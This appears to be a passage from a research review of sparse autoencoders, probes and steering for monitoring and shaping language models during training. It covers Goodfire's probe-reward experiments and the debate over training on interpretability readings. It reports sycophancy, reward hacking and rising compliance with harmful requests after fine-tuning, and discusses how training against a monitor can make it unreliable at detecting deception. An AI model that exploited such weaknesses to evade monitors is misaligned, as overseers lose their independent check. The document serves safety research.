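The most direct comparison between SAEs and simpler tools is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 training examples that expressed it, and the researchers added 72 that didn't. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and steered the model towards it. The difference-in-means method builds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, much as Nghiem and colleagues built their trait directions. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

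| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Most of the SAE's weakness at detection comes from the labels. The concepts were the SAE features' automatic descriptions, so a feature with a wrong description failed the test even if it represented something else well. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed 90% of the gap to the best method. But anyone who has those examples can compute a difference in means, which is simpler and slightly more accurate. Word counts also did well, which suggests that the synthetic texts made detection fairly easy.

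Good detection didn't bring good steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method and steered worse than the SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE-based probes with scarce examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and new kinds of input. The probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. SAEs might have been expected to help in these harder conditions, because a short list of meaningful features gives a classifier fewer ways to rely on accidental patterns in the data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that an SAE's reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

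In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data, including new jailbreaks. Linear probes did better than SAEs, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. A monitor's inputs also shift away from the data it was trained on whenever training changes the monitored model, but the team did not vary the model in this study.

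### When nobody knows what to look for

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts these results but argues that they concern only tasks like detection and steering, in which someone has named the concept beforehand. The paper proposes using SAEs for discovery, where the concept is the output, for example to find an unsuspected property that biases a model's answers.

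Research from 2026 supports using predefined concepts to monitor named traits more clearly than it supports using SAEs for discovery. Nghiem and colleagues' seven directions tracked named traits during fine-tuning better than an SAE did, though the SAE was tiny. The best candidates for SAE discoveries are Vetter and colleagues' jailbreak and sarcasm features, and Du and colleagues' evidence that reinforcement learning mainly changed how a model presented its answers. But Vetter and colleagues already knew that their models misbehaved, and lenient grading was enough to suggest Du and colleagues' result without an SAE.

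In each case the SAE gave researchers something specific to test, but the evidence doesn't show that an SAE was necessary. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found that simple methods could match SAEs at two discovery tasks, spotting misleading correlations and spotting poor-quality data. A stronger test would be to secretly change a model, then compare what one team finds using an SAE with what another finds without one. None of these 2026 studies did this.

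Instability is also a bigger problem for discovering new concepts than for detecting known ones. Researchers can use labelled examples to find the feature that best matches a known concept in any SAE. But they can only discover a new concept if the SAE has learned a feature for it, and an SAE trained with a different seed might not have.

Developers can use the two kinds of tool in sequence, and Wu and colleagues also describe them as complementary. An SAE comparison between two checkpoints might reveal a feature for flattering answers. Developers could then write examples of flattery, use them to compute a difference in means or train a probe, and track that direction or probe for the rest of the run. They would still need to update it as the model changes.

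### Why a feature rises

Suppose a frozen SAE has two features for three-dimensional activations, "agrees with the user" along (1, 0, 0) and "formal tone" along (0, 1, 0). On a test prompt, the first feature's activation rises from 1 to 2 between two checkpoints. At least three changes in the model could produce that reading.

| | Activation | "Agrees" | "Formal" | Share of squared length not reconstructed |
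|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Later, real learning | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Later, larger scale | (2, 4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0% |
| Later, stale SAE | (2, 2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 53% |

In the third row, every entry has doubled. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a uniform increase may have little effect on what the next layer computes. Relative to the activation's length, the "agrees" reading is 0.45 both before and after the doubling. But if the SAE subtracts a threshold of 0.8, the reading rises from 0.2 to 1.2, a sixfold increase from an activation that only doubled. Rescaling the activations before encoding them is therefore safer than correcting the readings afterwards.

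Shifts of this size occurred in Pythia-160M, where Stecher and colleagues found that the average length of activations in an early layer fell from 33.4 at step 40,000 to 13.6 at the end of training. If nothing else had changed, every feature's activation in a frozen SAE without thresholds would have fallen by 59%.

In the last row, the model has learned a new concept that adds (1, 0, 3) to the activation. The SAE has no feature for this concept, but the concept overlaps slightly with "agrees" and so raises that reading. Researchers can detect the problem here from the reconstruction error, but they couldn't if the new concept lay entirely within the directions the SAE already covers. They should therefore also check which texts now activate the "agrees" feature.

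A reading that passes these checks can still be an artifact of one SAE or describe something the model doesn't use, and each possibility needs its own control.

| Control | Result that counts against the reading | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activation length at each checkpoint | Most features rise by the same factor | Changes in direction |
| Reconstruction error at each checkpoint | The error grows along with the feature | New concepts within the SAE's existing directions |
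| Second seed | The other SAE has no matching feature, or its match stays flat | Stable features that the model doesn't use |
| Partly random SAE | It produces as many rising features | Real changes that random features also pick up |
| Deleting or adding the direction | Behaviour changes no more than with random directions | Effects on prompts outside the test |

Suppose 310 of 10,000 features double between two checkpoints in the trained SAE, and 300 of 10,000 double between the same checkpoints in the partly random one. A doubling would then be almost no evidence on its own, and developers would need to see a larger rise, or a doubling in a feature they had chosen in advance.

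Deleting the direction is the only control here that tests whether the model relies on the feature. Suppose the new model accepts 31% of users' false claims. If deleting the direction lowers this to 12%, while deleting random directions of the same size leaves it near 30%, the model probably uses the feature when it accepts false claims. With the stale SAE, deleting the direction would also remove part of the new concept, so developers should check unrelated behaviour too.

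A reading can mislead even when the SAE is new. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000 of Pythia-160M's training, Stecher and colleagues saw the number of active features in the last layer fall from 612 to 39, while the model's loss on held-out text kept improving. Taken at face value, the count would mean the layer had lost 94% of its features.

The reconstruction check shows that the SAE had stopped working there. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average did. A new SAE trained on ten times as much data found 38 active features instead of 37, so more data did not fix the problem. Three measurements that don't require an SAE show that the layer itself had changed between those two steps: the average length of its activations rose from 62 to 99, their largest entry fell from 108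 to 15, and the effective number of dimensions they occupied fell from 84 to 28.

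## What happens when the readings are used to change training?

Developers who trust a reading can use it to change what a model learns, as well as to decide whether to stop a run. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this "intentional design" in his essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). Today, developers usually choose the data and the objective, train the model, test it and try again. McGrath wants readings from inside the model to guide training as it happens.

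### Splitting a gradient by SAE feature

Developers first need to know what a piece of text would teach a model. McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but also makes it always talk like a pirate.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the gradient at each token, which shows how the loss would change if the residual stream there changed. Each SAE feature gets a score:

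score = average over tokens of [ activation × (feature direction · gradient) ]

The gradient points towards higher loss, so a negative score means that strengthening the feature would lower the loss. Training therefore tends to strengthen that feature. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the feature directions are (1, 0) for arithmetic and (0, 1) for pirate speech.

| Token | Gradient | Arithmetic activation | Pirate activation |
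|---|---|---|---|
| "Arrr" | (−0.2, −0.6) | 0 | 2 |
| "seven" | (−0.5, −0.1) | 3 | 1 |

The score for arithmetic is (0 × −0.2 + 3 × −0.5) / 2 = −0.75, and the score for pirate speech is (2 × −0.6 + 1 × −0.1) / 2 = −0.65. This text would strengthen both. McGrath's real example also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", neither of which anyone would have chosen to teach.

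McGrath calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky". A feature that is inactive on the text always scores zero, so the method can't show that the text is creating a new concept. It also depends on the SAE having a reliable feature for each lesson, and SAEs often don't.

### Why blocking a direction is said to fail

According to McGrath, removing the pirate direction from the gradient before updating the weights eventually fails, because training on the text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. The essay reports no experiment to support this.

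For example, suppose two numbers describe a model's output, one for arithmetic and one for pirate style. The model starts at (1, 0), and matching the training text requires (3, 2). The pirate-style number is the sum of two weights, p and q, both starting at 0. If developers block all updates to p, the pirate-style number is still 2 too low, so gradient descent raises q to 2. The model ends at (3, 2), the same output it would have reached without the block.

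Suppose the developers instead add (0, 2) to the output during training. The style is correct from the start, so training changes only the arithmetic. When they stop adding (0, 2), the model's output is (3, 0).

This is the idea behind "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients). Developers try to arrange training so that the network can do well without learning the unwanted lesson. Gradient routing has a similar aim. It lets the network learn unwanted material, but in a part that developers later delete.

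### Adding or removing a concept during fine-tuning

#### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Each is a difference in means. The "evil" vector that Nghiem and colleagues compared with their monitor is a persona vector.

Chen and colleagues used the vectors to predict how a dataset would change a model's character. They compared the training answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the sycophancy direction than the model's own, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic.

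They also used the vectors to prevent such changes. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the residual stream during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, like the (0, 2) added in the example.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this independently on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that teaches sycophancy and, separately, on data that teaches hallucination (made-up facts). Without steering, the models then showed the trait in 89 to 100% of cases. The table gives the results for the strongest steering they tried. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, that the model complied with.

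| Model | Trait in the data | Trait expression with steering | Attack success, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

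Steering weakened the traits but left most of them in place. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the large effect on refusals. That effect was mostly good here, perhaps because the hallucination data had damaged refusals and steering limited the damage. But on XSTest, another safety test, steering against sycophancy raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

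#### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training instead of adding it. At every step, it deletes the concept's directions from the residual stream, both when the model computes its output and when the gradients flow back, so later layers can't use those directions to fit the data.

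The model could still learn the concept in some other form. Whether it does may depend on whether it can fit the data without the concept. A model trained on bad medical advice can fit the data by becoming malicious in general or by learning only to give bad medical advice. If CAFT makes the first harder, the model can still do the second. In the pirate example, every text contains pirate speech, so the model can't fit the data without learning it.

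*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT, preventative steering and other methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. In each experiment, the training data taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one, the model learned from dangerous extreme-sports advice written in French, and the aim was for it to answer in French without becoming broadly misaligned. This is a stricter test than preventing misalignment alone, which a method could pass by stopping the model from learning anything.

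On average, preventative steering gave one of the best trade-offs among the existing methods, and CAFT did worse. The best results came from Riché and colleagues' own method, which adds a small set of weights already trained to produce the unwanted trait, keeps them frozen during training and then removes them. The confidence intervals are wide and the results varied a lot between experiments, so the ranking is tentative.

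The principle also works without interpretability. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the prompt during training and drop the request afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite a report that this reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in production training. However, inoculation prompting works poorly when a prompt can't bring out the behaviour. Preventative steering succeeded in two of three such experiments, and CAFT did slightly better than prompting.

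### Finding unwanted lessons before training

Developers can also use SAE readings to inspect the data before training starts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for preference training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the model learns to favour answers like the chosen one. Their main dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 examples.

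They ran an SAE on the chosen and rejected answers and grouped related features. They predicted that training would strengthen the groups that were more active on the chosen answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58.

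The 0.9 comes from comparing SAE readings of the data with SAE readings of the model's answers to prompts from Dolci itself, so it is not a success rate for predicting behaviour. Separate tests confirmed some of the predicted behaviours. After training, the model complied with more harmful requests, and the data contained many examples that rewarded such compliance when the request was framed as fiction.

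The method also found problems that nobody was looking for. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, general tests showed almost no change in sycophancy, but the SAE readings pointed to a narrow exception. The trained model did flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions. Because the general tests missed this, the result is better evidence that SAEs can discover problems than the earlier studies of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The next step is to check whether a language model reading the same examples would also find the problem.

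#### Taking a concept out of the reward

Bhalla and colleagues treat steering, inoculation prompting, data filtering and changes to the reward as versions of one idea. Reward training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible solution is then

final probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a plain answer and a pirate answer, the rewards are 1 and 2, and β is 1. The trained model gives the pirate answer 73% of the time. If developers subtract 1 from the reward whenever a "pirate" feature is active, the two rewards are equal and the share stays at 50%. Steering and prompting aim for the same result by making the pirate answer more likely during training, so that the model doesn't have to learn it.

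To test this, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote answers for 5% of the training prompts to mention goblins. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers on standard tests. All four methods substantially reduced these mentions. Deleting individual words from the data worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which don't depend on a few words.

Real problems were harder to fix. Goodfire reports that its methods prevented the loss of safety while keeping a similar gain on benchmarks, but only partly reduced the flattery about physics and a tendency to invent web links.

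*Guiding LLM Post-training Data Engineering with Model Internals from Sparse Autoencoders* uses SAE readings to estimate the diversity, difficulty and quality of training problems for reinforcement learning, then filters and orders the problems using those estimates.

### A probe on a frozen copy as the reward

Goodfire's most developed experiment uses probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model, in three repeated steps:

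1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model sees it again in a separate context and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the response is.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web, produced the labels used to train the probes. Using Gemini to provide the reward for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

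The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text written by the model being trained. That model can therefore affect the reward only through its text, not directly through its own activations. The probe's score is used as an ordinary reward, so no gradient passes through the probe.

#### What the 58% includes

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only a small part of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

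| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims | 13 |

The full system also generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and uses the probes to select one. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, so roughly half of the headline reduction doesn't require changing the model.

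The 10% improvement doesn't seem to come from caution, since the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6). Its MMLU score fell by 2 percentage points, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most 1 point. But Gemini helped both label the training data and grade the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without the evaluation revealing them.

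#### Did the probes keep working?

The monitoring probes could still detect false claims by the model after training. On answers without inserted corrections, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of all false claims. Corrections selected using the reward probes were also equally good whether the probes ran on the trained model or the frozen copy. These results are encouraging, but they cover one behaviour in one model over 360 training steps, and Prasad and colleagues say more training might change them.

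*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows why the choice of measure matters. It trained a probe on a base model to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then used the same probe after reinforcement learning. In ten runs where the model's behaviour had collapsed, the probe still ranked the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its original threshold no longer worked, because a positive score was supposed to mean "derivable" and the problems without a derivable answer now averaged between +2 and +13.

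### Goodfire's results and its aims

Some of intentional design is a published result and some of it is still a plan.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Probes on a frozen copy can supply a useful reward | Published result on one 12-billion-weight model |
| SAE readings can predict what preference data will teach | Published result, with the main test on an 8-billion-weight model |
| Some changes to gradient flow have held up under long training | Statement in the February essay, without data |
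| A written request such as "stop talking like a pirate" can become a precise change to the weights | Aim |
| A language model can follow written principles to decide what another model learns from each example | Aim |
| Developers can watch concepts strengthen or weaken during a live run | On the company's roadmap in June 2026 |

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a commercial platform. On its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire promises to diagnose problems inside a model and shape its behaviour. In a later interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief Dan Balsam describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, for $1,000 a month. Balsam says the company has repeated its data predictions on much larger open models, including Kimi K3, and has begun to extend them to reinforcement learning.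 One user reportedly edited a model's weights to rescue a reinforcement learning run that had collapsed. These claims come from the seller and have not yet been published in as much detail as the results in the two papers.

### Should developers train on these readings?

Some AI safety researchers call training on interpretability readings "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a co-author of the CAFT paper, defends research on the technique but takes no position on whether developers should use it to train the most advanced models. The two sides disagree about three premises.

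#### Training on a reading eventually degrades it

Studies have found that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable. Critics expect this to happen with any reading, given enough training. They also doubt that splitting a gradient into named parts avoids the problem, because nobody can name every part correctly.

Defenders reply that the outcome depends on the method. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so if the data allows an acceptable one, an intervention only has to make the unwanted one harder to learn. The frozen-copy experiment supports this view over a short training run. It doesn't show that the approach would work for deception, or under the much longer training that leading developers use. Balsam also calls the evidence mixed and says that a probe may stay reliable under one kind of training but not another.

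#### Developers would lose an independent check

Many researchers hope to use interpretability as a final test of whether a model is deceptive. A test is most informative when nobody has trained the model to pass it. If developers train on internal readings and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, the behaviour may be gone or just harder to detect. If they train on outputs alone, they can still use those readings to check which has happened.

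McGrath proposes that developers use tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, during training and reserve slower ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for the final test. McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, in which case they could fail together.

The defenders' essay adds that interpretability isn't yet a dependable test, since its author doesn't trust any existing lie detector. That makes losing the test less harmful now, but critics mainly worry about losing a better one later.

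Researchers could measure how much training with a probe reward reduces another tool's accuracy. They could set that tool aside before training, never use it to choose data or rewards, and compare its accuracy on models trained with and without the probe reward. Prasad and colleagues' monitoring probes come close to this, because the reward didn't use their scores directly. But the researchers still used those probes to choose which claims the model practised on, and the probes read the same kind of information as the reward probes.

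#### Companies would adopt it too early

Critics expect AI companies to use any method that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. They think companies should have to show that a method is safe before using it, and they worry that research like Goodfire's makes companies more likely to skip that step.

The defenders' essay argues that companies are unlikely to use the readings in training soon, because they would have to modify complex training systems. A commenter disagrees, estimating that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. The author partly accepts this for probe rewards, and notes that ordinary reward models already resemble a probe on a model's last layer. Reward models have been used for a long time, which suggests that such rewards don't ruin interpretability, though nobody in the discussion cites a measurement of their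 effect on it.
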